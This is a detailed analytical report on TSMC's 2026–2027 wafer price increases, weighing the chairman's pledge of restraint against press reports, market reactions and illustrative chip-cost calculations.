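TSMC's restraint does not make AI accelerators cheap, because supply is limited by how many wafers TSMC can process and how many packages it can assemble, and cloud companies compete for whatever is produced. If a design house would pay $30,000 for a wafer and TSMC charges $20,000, the design house keeps the other $10,000 and still sells its accelerators at the market price. The policy costs TSMC's shareholders money and mainly benefits some of the most profitable companies in the world. In April, Fontanelli asked whether the "super normal returns" elsewhere in the AI supply chain had changed TSMC's thinking about its margins. Huang answered only that long-term planning is a continuous process.

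A low price also means that TSMC has to ration wafers, deciding which customers go without when demand exceeds supply. Wei said in April that TSMC does not "play favorites", but any division of scarce wafers favours some customers over others. A higher price would leave more of that decision to the buyers. It would also discourage them from asking for more than they need, a habit TSMC now has to counter by inspecting data centres.

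The third objection relies on Wei's own statement that competitors have no shortcut. If he is right, customers have nowhere else to go for several years, and TSMC could charge much more without losing many of them. It is then hard for Wei to argue that TSMC must be careful not to drive customers to its rivals.

TSMC has an answer to each of these complaints, though some are better than others. It can reply to the complaint about lost profit that a higher price would not produce more chips for years. Wei said in January that the year's capital spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, and TSMC already had the cash to build. So for now, a steep increase would mostly move profit from its customers to TSMC. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants the shortage to end sooner, but it will not satisfy shareholders, who would gain from the increase.

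TSMC has a stronger reply on rationing. If wafers went to the highest bidder, AI companies would outbid phone companies and take most of the advanced capacity. TSMC would then depend even more on a single market, which Wei himself is nervous about, and would have driven away the customers it would need if that market shrank.

Customers' threat to leave is weak now, but "no shortcuts" describes how long a rival needs to catch up, and rivals may still do so. TSMC plans to start volume production of A14 in 2028, so design houses are already choosing whether to use it, and a price shock in 2026 would have reached them while they were deciding. According to 张, Wei said in October that more customers were working on A14 than had been working on 2nm at the same stage. These customers may trust TSMC or see no good alternative, and it is impossible to tell which from their number.

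These replies are better reasons to avoid a sudden jump than to keep prices where they are. A customer that knows about an increase in advance, can afford it and sees TSMC's costs rising has little reason to feel cheated. By October Wei was leaving room for such increases. He told investors that the value of semiconductors in the global supply chain would keep rising, giving TSMC and its customers more opportunities to capture value. After press reports of marked price increases, he described wafer pricing as flexible and said it would vary with the technology and the place of production, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*.

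## TSMC's prices before and after the statement

Journalists had been reporting price increases for four months by the time Wei called TSMC's pricing flexible in October. TSMC had also raised prices before June. Reports of these increases come from leaks, research firms and articles that repeat other articles, and some contradict each other.

### Increases before June 2026

TSMC was raising prices before the current shortage. Nikkei reported that TSMC would charge 5% to 8% more from early 2023, depending on the node. TechPowerUp wrote that the company had apparently contacted customers early so they could adjust their plans.

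DIGITIMES reported during 2025 that TSMC would raise prices for 5nm, 4nm and 3nm wafers by 5% to 10% in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* lists increases of 5% for phone processors, 7% for computer processors and 10% for large AI and other HPC chips. Customers who also bought older nodes might get better terms. Mishra's *TSMC to Raise Advanced Chip Prices 3%-10% From 2026* cites Taiwanese reports of increases of 3% to 10% from 1 January 2026, with further increases every year until 2029.

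There is good evidence that this increase took effect. TrendForce's *Strong AI Momentum to Drive 24.8% Growth in Foundry Revenue in 2026*, published in March, found that TSMC had raised its 2026 prices on every node at 5/4nm and below, and did not rule out further increases in later years. TrendForce gave no percentage in that finding, so the evidence for the size of the increase still comes from DIGITIMES's sources. Samsung told its customers in late 2025 that their 5/4nm prices would rise too.

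Customers also pay more each time they move to a newer node. Tom's Hardware lists rumoured wafer prices of $16,000 for 5nm, $18,000 to $20,000 for 3nm and $30,000 for 2nm. At those prices, a design house that moves from 3nm to 2nm would pay at least 50% more per wafer even if TSMC did not raise the price of either node. Neither reading of Wei's pledge covers this increase, because the customer is buying a different product.

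### Did 3nm prices rise in mid-2026?

Shortly before the shareholders' meeting, SemiMedia's *TSMC may raise 3nm prices* (2026), dated 1 June, reported that TSMC was considering a larger and faster increase, of up to 15% for 3nm wafers in the second half of the year and perhaps another 5% to 10% in 2027. At the top of both ranges, a $20,000 wafer would cost $25,300 by 2027.

Two later articles could suggest that the 15% increase on 3nm happened, but neither confirms it. On 23 June the newsletter Culpium reported that some price rises had already begun, and assumed in its estimates that they would take effect in the second half. It did not report a 15% rise on 3nm. TechNode's *TSMC to raise mature-node foundry prices starting January 2027* (2026) mentions in passing that TSMC had previously raised prices for nodes such as 3nm, which could easily refer to the January 2026 increase.

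Nikkei Asia's July report contradicts both the size and the timing. According to *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, TSMC chose to wait until the start of 2027 to raise its prices so that customers could adjust their own prices.

TSMC's accounts offer a rough check. If wafer sales grew as fast as total revenue, then:

growth in 3nm revenue = (new 3nm share ÷ old 3nm share) × growth in total revenue

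The 3nm share of wafer revenue rose from 25% in the first quarter to 30% in the second, while total revenue grew about 12%, so 3nm revenue grew about 34%. In the third quarter the share reached 33% and total revenue grew 16.2%, so 3nm revenue grew about 28%. Because TSMC rounds the shares, each growth estimate could be off by around five percentage points. But 3nm revenue growth did not speed up in the third quarter, when a mid-year price increase would have appeared. If TSMC had charged 15% more for every 3nm wafer from July, the number of wafers sold would have grown only about 11%, after growing about 34% the quarter before. Such a slowdown is possible, since new capacity arrives unevenly, but the figures can be explained without a price increase.

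An increase of that size would also have added more than a percentage point to gross margin, but the margin fell by 1.3 points in the third quarter. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the fall to growing shipments of 2nm chips. In the October remarks that 张 transcribed, chief financial officer Wendell Huang said efficiency and better use of capacity had supported the margin, and did not mention prices. The general 15% increase on 3nm therefore probably did not happen, though some customers may still have paid more during 2026, as Culpium's sources said.

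### Three reports in five weeks

Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* was the first detailed report after the shareholders' meeting. Journalist Tim Culpan, who writes the newsletter from Taipei, relied on several unnamed sources. They said TSMC's leaders had been telling sales staff since early in the year to find ways to charge more, after seeing memory makers do so. Staff were to justify the increases by pointing to TSMC's technology.

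Some customers were surprised that the increases included 7nm, a node that dates from 2018. Earlier rumours had concerned only 3nm, which brought in a quarter of wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026, while all nodes from 7nm down, including 3nm, brought in three quarters. Culpan received conflicting figures for the increases but estimated that most increases were between 5% and 10%. Where the higher prices had not yet taken effect, TSMC had told customers to include them in their purchase orders.

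According to Culpium, TSMC first warned customers of price increases around its North American symposium in April, well before Wei spoke to shareholders. If that is right, Wei ruled out sudden increases while TSMC's sales staff were already preparing customers for ordinary ones. Culpium's timeline also makes the Central News Agency's machine-translated line about TSMC "working on" higher prices more believable.

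Reports of price increases on mature nodes followed on 13 July. 赵, in *报道：台积电已通知客户，成熟制程2027年1月起涨价、预计涨幅为个位数百分比*, relayed an article in Taiwan's Economic Daily News that said TSMC had told several design houses its prices would rise from January 2027. The increase would be TSMC's first on mature nodes in more than three years, which fits the increase Nikkei reported for early 2023. Economic Daily News expected a single-digit percentage increase that would vary by customer and product, with final prices to follow in the fourth quarter.

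Nikkei Asia's report of 21 July covered both groups of nodes and gave the most detailed terms. According to Kalia and Shah's summary for Reuters, TSMC planned to raise base prices by 5% to 10% and to charge up to 10% more for mature nodes such as 12nm, 16nm and 28nm. Customers who wanted more HPC chips than they had originally committed to would pay a further 10% to 15%, which could bring the total increase on those additional wafers to around 25%. Nikkei's sources said the talks began in June and ended in July, but did not say whether they began before or after 4 June.

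TSMC neither confirmed nor denied these reports. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company does not comment on pricing and that its pricing strategy is "strategic, not opportunistic." Huang had used almost the same words with investors in January, before any of the reports, so this is a standard reply that TSMC could give whether a report was true or false. Culpium, which received the same answer in June, took it as a tacit admission.

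### From the October call to the November notices

In September, *台積電傳2027年再漲一波！晶圓代工最高喊漲6% 蘋果成本壓力升溫* (黃, 2026) cited DIGITIMES as reporting that TSMC would raise prices by about 3% to 6% from January 2027, with 2nm and 3nm towards the top of that range. TSMC would negotiate prices for mature and specialised processes case by case. The range may be lower than Nikkei's 5% to 10% because of averaging, since large customers tend to get better terms, or because DIGITIMES spoke to different customers.

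Wei could have corrected these figures on the third-quarter earnings call on 15 October, but he gave none of his own. He said that prices depend on technology and place of production, 三立新聞網 reported, which fits a range of increases better than a single percentage. Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that TSMC already charged roughly 15% more for wafers made in Arizona than for those made in Taiwan. A customer whose production moves to Arizona may therefore face a much larger increase than the general one.

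Most of the confusion about TSMC's 2027 prices comes from larger figures published in November. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) cites a TrendForce forecast that prices across the whole foundry industry will rise 5% to 20% in 2027. TrendForce expects the steepest increases on 8-inch wafers, which are smaller than the 12-inch (300-millimetre) wafers used in modern plants and mostly carry older kinds of chip. On 12-inch wafers, the change will depend on the node.

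The shortage of 8-inch wafers has its own causes. TSMC and Samsung have been closing 8-inch capacity since the second half of 2025, while AI servers need more of the power-management chips made on these wafers. TrendForce (2026) estimated in May that the ten largest foundries were using nearly 90% of their 8-inch capacity, up from about 80% in 2025. TSMC has helped create this shortage, but it earns most of its revenue elsewhere, so the 20% figure is a poor guide to what Nvidia will pay for 3nm wafers. An older figure of 5% to 20% for some foundries' 8-inch prices for 2026, relayed by GMT8 Press, is easy to mistake for the new forecast.

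The November price increases are harder to attribute to TSMC specifically. *晶圓代工明年再漲價 漲幅最高逾2成* (黃, 2026) reported on 17 November that Taiwanese design houses had been receiving notices of increases from 10% to more than 20% for 2027. Industry sources said that all the foundries they worked with, including TSMC, would charge more. The article gives no separate figure for TSMC, and it compares these increases, which cover a group of foundries, with lower percentages that Nikkei reported in July for a single company.

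There are at least three ways to explain the higher range:

- The largest increases may come from other foundries. UMC began raising prices in July and Vanguard International Semiconductor has raised them as well, according to Tom's Hardware. Both are Taiwanese foundries that specialise in mature nodes.
- TSMC may have settled on more for its mature nodes than it had indicated in July. The Economic Daily News expected final prices in the fourth quarter, which is when these notices went out.
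- Some notices may combine a base increase with a surcharge, which together could exceed 20% under Nikkei's terms.

The first explanation is the most likely. The notices went to Taiwanese design houses, many of which make inexpensive chips on mature nodes, and TrendForce expects the sharpest increases on the oldest wafers. But nobody has published a TSMC notice from November, so a TSMC increase above 10% on some products remains possible.

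| Reported | Source | Whose prices | Size | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | DIGITIMES, via Tom's Hardware | TSMC, 5nm to 3nm | 5–10% | 2026 |
| 1 June 2026 | SemiMedia | TSMC, 3nm | Up to 15% | Second half of 2026, unconfirmed |
| 23 June | Culpium | TSMC, 7nm and below | About 5–10% | Some by June 2026 |
| 13 July | Economic Daily News, via 赵 | TSMC, mature nodes | Single digits | January 2027 |
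| 21 July | Nikkei Asia, via Tom's Hardware | TSMC, 7nm and below | 5–10% | Start of 2027 |
| 21 July | Nikkei Asia, via Reuters | TSMC, mature nodes | Up to 10% | Start of 2027 |
| 21 July | Nikkei Asia, via Tom's Hardware | TSMC, extra HPC volume | A further 10–15% | Start of 2027 |
| September | DIGITIMES, via 黃 | TSMC, varying by node | 3–6% | January 2027 |
| November | TrendForce, via TechSpot | Foundries in general | 5–20% | 2027 |
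| 17 November | 黃 | Several foundries, TSMC's share unknown | 10% to over 20% | Early 2027 |

### How far to trust the reports

Dozens of articles describe TSMC's increases for 2027, but only a few contain original reporting. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC is reportedly hiking prices for all advanced nodes* and Zafar's *TSMC Follows Samsung and SK Hynix Into Price Surge* soon repeated Culpium's account, and both credit it. The summary of a TechNews article published the next day lists the same nodes and the same 5% to 10%, but credits "industry sources". The four articles may therefore provide only one confirmation, though a reader could easily count two or more.

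Reuters, Tom's Hardware and TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Declines To Confirm Report of 2027 Price Hikes* also repeated Nikkei's report without adding their own sources on the size of the increases. Reuters and TaiwanPlus did add that TSMC refused to comment. In November, TechSpot linked its account of the notices to an article in Taiwan's Commercial Times dated 17 November. 黃's article came out the same day with the same range and estimate of the damage to design houses' margins, so the two articles probably share an origin.

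TrendForce publishes its analysts' own findings, such as the one in March that TSMC had raised its 2026 prices, and also has a separate news desk that summarises other outlets' reporting. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans Up to 10% Price Hikes in 2027* (2026) comes from the news desk and takes its figures for TSMC's planned increases from Nikkei, so those figures are not a separate TrendForce estimate.

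Banks' forecasts add a little more information. Nomura forecast price increases of 5% to 10% on 2nm, 3nm and 5nm more than a week before Nikkei's report, so it did not rely on that report, though it could have drawn on Culpium. JPMorgan expected increases of 8% to 10% on advanced nodes. Analysts speak to suppliers and customers, but they also read the same newspapers, and their forecasts are not evidence that TSMC quoted anyone a price.

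That leaves four original reports on TSMC's next increase, from Culpium, the Economic Daily News, Nikkei and DIGITIMES, all based on unnamed sources. These sources could lose business by speaking openly, so their anonymity is not suspicious in itself, but they may have motives for talking. For example, a design house could use a widely reported increase in its costs to justify charging its own customers more. The outlets may also have relied on some of the same sources.

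All four reports describe price increases on the nodes they cover, and none puts TSMC's general increase above 10%. They differ on the exact range, as would be expected from confidential talks in which each customer sees only its own price. TSMC has therefore very likely agreed higher prices for 2027, and most base increases are fairly likely to be between 3% and 10%. The surcharge is less certain because only Nikkei reports it. Only Culpium reports that some customers were already paying more in June, and Nikkei's start date suggests that this was not true of TSMC's customers in general.

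### Compared with the memory surge

TSMC's reported price increases are much smaller than those for memory, which roughly tripled in price in half a year. A 3nm AI wafer would cost 10% more after the top-rate increase for 2026 and 21% more after a second 10% increase in 2027. Culpium's figure for memory, a rise of 65% to 90% in the first quarter, is lower than TrendForce's, but even 65% is more than three times the two-year increase AI designers would face.

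The two industries also differ in how much warning buyers get. Some buyers of phone memory learned their second-quarter prices only after the quarter had begun. Under Nikkei's timetable, TSMC's customers have more than five months between the end of the talks and the new prices. If Culpium is right about April, some customers heard about the increase roughly eight months before it was due.

That notice could be shorter in practice, because 黃's September article describes the 2027 prices as applying to wafers that come out of the plant from January. Wafers spend months in production, so some of these would have been started in the autumn of 2026. A customer who knew the price in July could still decide whether to start them, but by mid-November part of the January output was probably already in production. The November notices therefore give customers about six weeks by the calendar, but possibly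 no useful warning for some wafers.

### Each increase against the two readings

The 2026 increase took effect before Wei spoke, so it cannot have broken the pledge on either reading. Most of the later increases start in January 2027, so they have not broken it yet. In the table, "from January" means that they would break the pledge then, if the reports are correct.

| Reported change | Broad reading: no increases | Narrow reading: no sudden or several-fold increases |
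|---|---|---|
| Up to 15% on 3nm in mid-2026 | Would have been broken | Arguable, but it probably did not happen |
| Culpium's 5–10%, where already charged in 2026 | Broken | Kept on size, unclear on notice |
| Single-digit or up to 10% on mature nodes | Broken from January | Kept |
| 5–10% on advanced nodes, or DIGITIMES's 3–6% | Broken from January | Kept |
| 10–15% surcharge on extra HPC volume | Broken from January, unless it covers only base prices | Kept, if TSMC set the terms before customers ordered |
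| More than 20% with six weeks' notice, if TSMC sent such a notice | Broken from January | Arguable |

Under the broad reading, TSMC fails almost every test. Tom's Hardware used that reading when it contrasted Culpium's findings with what it called TSMC's earlier statement that it would refrain from raising prices. But if Culpium's sources are right, TSMC was already warning customers of increases when Wei made the statement. Under the broad reading, he would then have been telling shareholders something untrue, just after telling them that he would like to charge more. This is another reason to doubt that he meant the statement broadly.

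Under the narrow reading, the planned base increases are easy to reconcile with what Wei said, because they are about as large as those of earlier years and TSMC negotiated them months ahead. The surcharge is also compatible with his statement, although it brings the price of some wafers closest to what a shortage would allow. Whether the surcharge is fair depends on how the original commitment was set. A design house that deliberately asked for too little could have avoided it, but one that was allocated less than it requested would be paying extra for wafers it had wanted all along.

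The two doubtful cases depend on how much notice customers had. If TSMC raised prices in mid-2026 on orders that customers had already placed, even 5% could count as sudden. Culpium mentions customers who were surprised that 7nm was included, but not whether TSMC changed the price of existing orders. For the November notices, it is unclear how much of the range applies to TSMC. If TSMC raised the price of a mature node by more than 20% and first disclosed the increase six weeks before it applied, a customer who had been told in July to expect single digits would have good reason to call it sudden, even though it would be far smaller than any of the memory makers' increases.

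## How customers, rivals, investors and analysts responded

TSMC's prices are confidential, and customers that depend on it for scarce wafers have little to gain from complaining in public. Among customers, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has the best-documented view. He defended TSMC's right to charge more in 2024, two years before Wei's remarks. After Wei said he had complained to Huang about how expensive Nvidia's products were, PC Gamer quoted Huang as saying that raising prices was "consistent with the value they deliver". At the Computex trade fair in Taipei in 2025, a reporter asked Huang about the extra cost of chips made in the United States. He said "it doesn't matter" and called TSMC's pricing "consistent and fair for everyone", according to Wccftech's *TSMC’s US Arizona Plant Could Hike Chip Prices*.

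The evidence for 2026 is weaker. DIGITIMES reported in June that Huang had "repeatedly backed" TSMC's price increases because its advanced processes and supply-chain services were difficult and highly valuable. DIGITIMES was paraphrasing Huang and may have been referring partly to his earlier comments. Huang did not go as far as calling TSMC's prices too low in any of these remarks.

Huang's own public warnings in 2026 were about memory prices and chip supply. In May, on a trip to Taiwan to meet Wei, he said rising memory prices could make consumer electronics more expensive, according to New Kerala's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Meets TSMC Chairman in Taiwan* (2026). At a briefing in Taipei reported by Herald Business (2026), he said chip supply remained tight. His support for TSMC is probably sincere, but Nvidia can also afford a 10% increase more easily than most of its competitors, which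 buy from TSMC too, and it needs TSMC's goodwill when wafers are short.

### Reactions to the 4 June remarks

TSMC's shares fell NT$40 on the day of the shareholders' meeting and closed at NT$2,385, according to PR Times' *TSMC Shareholder Meeting Fails to Boost Market; Taiwan Stocks Plunge 781 Points* (2026). That 1.6% loss was close to the 1.7% fall in the Taiex, Taiwan's main share index. Chotimah (2026), in *TAIEX Pulls Back from Record Peak, Ends 1.7% Lower*, attributed the index's fall to profit-taking after a record high, losses on Wall Street and renewed fighting in the Middle East. TSMC did slightly better than electronic technology stocks as a group, which lost 2.2%.

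Such a small difference is weak evidence of how investors took the pledge. If they had expected a 5% price increase and decided, after hearing Wei, that it would come a year late, the delay would cost TSMC $8.6 billion before tax, based on the 2026 revenue of about $172 billion that analysts were forecasting by July. The company was worth roughly $1.9 trillion, so its shares should have lost less than 0.5%. The whole market fell by more than three times as much that day, which would have made the effect impossible to detect.

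At TSMC's operating margin of about 60%, permanently giving up 5% of revenue would cut operating profit by about 8% a year. If investors had been counting on higher prices and now thought TSMC had renounced them for good, its shares should have fallen much further than the market. There is some sign that investors had been counting on higher prices. GMT8 Press' *TSMC (TSM.US) rises by more than 4%* (2026) linked a jump in the US-listed shares on 27 May to the rumour of a 15% increase on 3nm. The link is weak, but together with the quiet trading on 4 June it suggests that investors did not think TSMC had renounced higher prices for good.

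Commentators disagreed about whether TSMC was showing restraint. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram described Wei as betting that steady prices would keep customers loyal after the shortage. The Next Web wrote that TSMC had already begun raising prices for its most advanced chips, despite publicly committing to restraint.

### What customers said about the increases

News reports on the 2027 increases named many customers but quoted hardly any. Culpium reported that clients were surprised but did not name them. *TSMC to Raise Prices for Advanced and Mature Processes* (Seo, 2026) listed Nvidia, Apple, Google, Amazon, Qualcomm, Arm and MediaTek among TSMC's customers, and TrendForce gave a similar list of those the increases would affect. Neither article included comment from any of them on the new prices. Some may have commented elsewhere, such as on their earnings calls, but there is no well-documented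 public objection from a large customer.

Apple's public complaint about a supplier's prices concerned memory, not TSMC's chips. "We have never seen a component price increase this much, this quickly," the company said, according to PC Gamer, which also reported higher prices for Macs and iPads.

Several TSMC customers raised prices during the year. Reports in March said that AMD would charge more for its processors, and in August Ford and King (2026), in *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*, reported price increases at Nvidia. Both came before TSMC's reported 2027 prices were due to start. The increases show that chip designers could pass costs on, but not how the designers felt about TSMC.

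Commentators guessed at the effect on Apple. TrendForce's news desk cited a suggestion from the website TweakTown that Apple could be among the hardest hit, and an estimate from the Chinese site MyDrivers that Apple's foundry cost could rise by $10 to $20 per processor. That estimate combines TSMC's price increase with Apple's move to 2nm, and the move probably accounts for most of it. With 480 working phone processors per wafer, going from a $20,000 wafer to a $30,000 one adds about $21 to each chip, and a 10% increase on the newer wafer adds about $6 more. MyDrivers also suggested that Apple's phone chip might count as HPC and be subject to the surcharge, although TSMC reports smartphones as a separate category.

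TrendForce also suggested that Nvidia could be among the customers most affected. It cited analysts' estimates, reported by CNBC, that Nvidia would spend about $33 billion with TSMC in 2026. A 10% increase on the same purchases would cost Nvidia $3.3 billion a year, though a small design house with thin margins could find a much smaller increase harder to pay.

### Share prices after the reports

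TSMC makes up more than 40% of the Taiex, so comparing its shares with the index partly compares TSMC with itself. The last column below therefore shows an estimate of how the rest of the market moved, counting TSMC as 40% of the index.

| Session in Taipei | Preceding or same-day news | TSMC | Taiex | Rest of the market, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Wei's remarks | −1.6% | −1.7% | −1.7% |
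| 24 June | Culpium's report | −4.0% | −2.2% | −1.1% |
| 17 July | Earnings call the day before | −7.3% | −6.5% | −5.9% |
| 21 July | Nikkei's report | +3.9% | +4.2% | +4.4% |

TSMC's shares did much worse than the rest of the market on 24 June, when Taiwan News reported their fall to NT$2,390. News of higher prices should help a company's shares, at least if its customers have nowhere else to go. Dealers instead attributed the fall to a drop in American chip stocks and caution before results from the memory maker Micron, according to Focus Taiwan's *Led by TSMC, Taiwan shares tumble after heavy U.S. tech losses* (2026). The chip designer MediaTek, which would pay the higher prices, fell 5.5% that day.

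The July fall had more to do with spending than with pricing. Qasim and Tyagi (2026) wrote in *TSMC postQ* that investors focused on TSMC's larger investment budget and its warning that the faster 2nm expansion would reduce margins. Trading Economics' *TAIEX Reverses Morning Gains, Ends at 2-Month Low* (2026) said results were strong but fell short of very high expectations, on a day when chip stocks were already falling.

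TSMC's shares rebounded on 21 July, the date of Nikkei's report, but so did almost all other stocks. Focus Taiwan's *Taiex posts biggest point gain ever on strong tech stock rebound* quotes Kevin Su, an analyst at Hua Nan Securities, who attributed the rebound to recoveries in American and Korean chip shares and did not mention TSMC's prices. It is unclear whether Nikkei published its report before trading ended in Taipei.

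American investors had the news before their market opened. Benzinga (2026) reported that TSMC's US-listed shares were up nearly 4% in early trading and called the price report an additional boost. The Philadelphia index of chip companies, which had been more than 20% below its June record the previous Friday, closed up 5.2%, according to Reuters' *Wall St ends higher on chip stocks recovery; earnings in focus* (2026). Trading Economics' *US Stocks Advance on Chipmaker Rally* (2026) attributed the rally to strong export figures from Taiwan and South Korea. The rise across the sector could explain TSMC's early gain without the price report.

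Investors most clearly welcomed higher prices in December 2025, before the pledge. TSMC's shares rose 1.3% to a record NT$1,530 after Taiwanese media reported price increases for 2026, and dealers told Focus Taiwan that the reports had helped.

### What analysts expected and recommended

Analysts were forecasting price increases of up to about 10% long before the pledge. In 2024, Morgan Stanley predicted rises of up to that amount for the following year, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC may increase wafer pricing by 10% for 2025*. The bank judged from price talks that AI and HPC customers could tolerate paying about $20,000 instead of $18,000 for a 4nm-class wafer. Nomura's and JPMorgan's forecasts for 2027 were on a similar scale. JPMorgan's analysts thought TSMC would use an increase of 8% to 10% to protect margins while it built expensive plants abroad, according to TrendForce's summary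 of a Barron's article.

Seo cites unnamed industry observers who considered the July terms more moderate than expected. They may have been comparing the terms with the rumour in May of a 15% increase within months.

Most forecasts for 2026 did not depend on higher prices. Qasim and Tyagi, who compile analysts' estimates at Visible Alpha, found that second-quarter wafer shipments were 4.8% above the average forecast, while the average selling price was lower than forecast. Analysts then raised their forecast for 2026 revenue by 4.1%, mainly because they expected TSMC to make more wafers and use more of its plants' capacity. Revenue from expensive 2nm wafers was about half what analysts had forecast, so the low average price is not evidence that TSMC was giving discounts. These estimates are also a poor guide to 2027, when the reported price increases take effect.

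Support for charging more came mostly through questions on TSMC's earnings calls, such as Hariharan's in July about capturing more of the value TSMC creates. Such questions show what an analyst thinks is possible, but they aren't recommendations. Kerry Huang of Concord Securities told Focus Taiwan in December that price increases, if confirmed, would probably mean continued strong sales growth in 2026, but didn't say whether TSMC should raise prices further.

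Fewer named people in the financial industry supported price restraint. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram article made the case for it most clearly, but it was written by a financial journalist and left open whether TSMC's approach or the memory makers' would win. Wei remains the policy's main public advocate.

### Rivals' prices and orders

TSMC was late to raise prices on mature nodes. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Raise Sub-3nm Prices 3-10% in 2026* (2025) reported that mature-node foundries, led by China's SMIC, had started a new round of increases by December 2025. UMC and Vanguard followed in 2026, and Seo says they were passing on higher costs. TSMC's increase is due in January 2027, so it cannot have prompted these moves, though rivals may have anticipated it.

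A price rise at TSMC may help smaller foundries keep their own prices up. Suppose a customer will use a smaller foundry only if its wafers cost at least 20% less than TSMC's. If TSMC charges $3,000 for a mature wafer, the smaller foundry can charge up to $2,400. If TSMC then raises its price by 10%, that limit rises to $2,640. The smaller foundry can charge the extra $240 or keep its price the same to try to win business, but it has little reason to hold its price if its production lines are full. TechSpot, citing TrendForce, reported in November that the Chinese foundries Hua Hong and Nexchip were running at high utilisation, and that Nexchip's customers had already accepted higher prices for the first half of 2027.

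Samsung's 5/4nm price increase also came before the pledge, at about the same time as TSMC's increase for 2026, so it is hard to tell whether either company was following the other.

Intel sells its own processors as well as foundry services. Seo and TaiwanPlus both say Intel raised prices in 2026, but the increases PC Gamer describes were for processors and do not show that Intel's foundry customers paid more. TSMC's increases could allow Intel to charge more for processors. AMD buys its wafers from TSMC, so if higher wafer prices lead AMD to charge more, Intel can do the same without becoming less competitive. Li (2026) reported in *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room* that the planned increases had started a discussion about this possibility. Intel's shares rose 8.6% on 21 July, but Trading Economics attributed the gain to planned job cuts.

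Rivals can match TSMC's price increases more easily than they can win its customers. On 4 June, Wei told reporters that rivals hoping to overtake TSMC were "essentially dreaming" (Han, 2026, *TSMC chair shrugs off Samsung challenge*). Wei has an interest in saying so, but JPMorgan's analysts reached a similar conclusion about Intel. They expected Intel to gain little from TSMC's higher prices because they thought TSMC would keep its technical lead with its next nodes, A16 and A14.

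The Samsung orders that analysts brought up on TSMC's April call came before Wei's remarks and the reports of 2027 price increases, so they were not a response to either. If the new prices drive customers away, rivals might announce the resulting orders within a year or two, but market shares would hardly change before about 2030.

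## What AI chip buyers pay, and how they get capacity

Most of TSMC's customers cannot move their current products to another foundry for years, so they will pay the 2027 prices. How much that hurts them depends on the wafer's share of the finished product's cost. For many, getting enough wafers at any price is the harder problem.

### From wafer price to chip cost

A buyer can work out what a higher wafer price adds to each chip by dividing the old and new prices by the number of working chips on the wafer and comparing the results. This example assumes that a wafer costs $20,000, the top of the rumoured range for 3nm, that it carries AI processors of 800 square millimetres each, and that 60% of them work. The wafer has the area for 88 processors, but only about 64 whole ones fit because its edge is round. The buyer gets 38 working chips at about $526 each, so an accelerator with two of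 them contains about $1,050 of silicon.

A large chip can have a lower yield than a phone chip made with the same quality of manufacturing. If defects fall on the wafer at random, the share of chips without one is roughly e^(−defects per cm² × chip area in cm²). A 60% yield on an 8 cm² chip implies about 0.064 defects per cm². At that rate, about 94% of 1 cm² phone processors would work, and each would cost about $36.

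A 10% increase in the wafer price adds $105 to the cost of the accelerator and less than $4 to that of the phone processor. Customers who want extra HPC volume would also pay the 10% to 15% surcharge that Tom's Hardware described. With the 10% increase and a 15% surcharge, the silicon for each accelerator would cost $263 more if the two percentages are added together, or $279 more if TSMC applies the surcharge to the increased price. A design house that pays the surcharge on only a fifth of its wafers would pay about $140 more per accelerator on average.

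The result changes with the assumptions, and yield matters as much as price:

| Assumed wafer price and yield | Good chips | Silicon per accelerator | Added by 10% | Added by 10% plus a 15% surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000, 60% | 38 | $1,053 | $105 | $279 |
| $20,000, 80% | 51 | $784 | $78 | $208 |
| $20,000, 40% | 25 | $1,600 | $160 | $424 |
| $30,000, 60% | 38 | $1,579 | $158 | $418 |

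In the first row, four more good chips per wafer would cancel the 10% increase. That means raising the yield from 60% to about 66%, which is realistic as a product matures. Designers can also raise the yield by building spare circuits into a large chip and selling it with the faulty parts switched off.

### What the increase does to the price of an accelerator

Memory probably costs the maker of an accelerator more than the processor chips do. The breakdown below is again an illustration, for an accelerator that sells for $30,000 and earns its designer a 75% gross margin.

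| Part of the price | Assumed amount | Share of selling price |
|---|---|---|
| Two processor chips | $1,050 | 3.5% |
| High-bandwidth memory | $3,000 | 10% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,000 | 3.3% |
| Boards, testing, spoiled units and other costs | $2,450 | 8.2% |
| Designer's gross profit | $22,500 | 75% |

On these figures, TSMC's 10% increase in wafer prices comes to about a third of one percent of the selling price. A 3.5% fall in memory costs would offset it, while a doubling of memory costs would add almost 30 times as much. TechSpot reported in November that packaging and testing prices had not risen further, but that design houses thought they might rise next. A 10% rise in packaging prices would add about as much to the cost as the wafer increase.

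The designer then has to decide how much of the increase to pass on. If it absorbs all $105, its gross margin falls from 75% to about 74.7%. If it raises the price by $105, it earns the same number of dollars as before. But many companies manage their business by gross margin, and a company that wants to keep exactly 75% has to raise the price by more than its costs went up:

price increase = cost increase ÷ (1 − gross margin) = $105 ÷ 0.25 = $420

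So if TSMC charges $105 more per accelerator, the buyer pays $420 more and the designer keeps the other $315. With the full surcharge, the extra cost is $279 and the buyer pays about $1,120 more. The accelerator's price still rises by only 1.4% in the first case and 3.7% in the second. For a cloud company that runs the accelerator around the clock for four years, $420 is 1.2 cents an hour.

Accelerator prices won't necessarily rise by 1.4%, because in a shortage accelerators sell for whatever buyers will pay. Ford and King reported price increases of more than 15% at Nvidia in August. If those applied to this accelerator, they would add at least $4,500. TSMC's prices could explain only a small part of that, so a buyer whose supplier blames a large increase on TSMC has good reason to ask how it was calculated.

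### Cheaper chips have less room

Many Taiwanese design houses make inexpensive chips and are in a much weaker position. TechSpot reports that their gross margins could fall by 4 to 5 percentage points if they cannot pass on the foundry increases for 2027. The size of that loss depends on how much of their revenue goes on wafers:

loss of gross margin in points = wafer cost as a share of revenue × price increase

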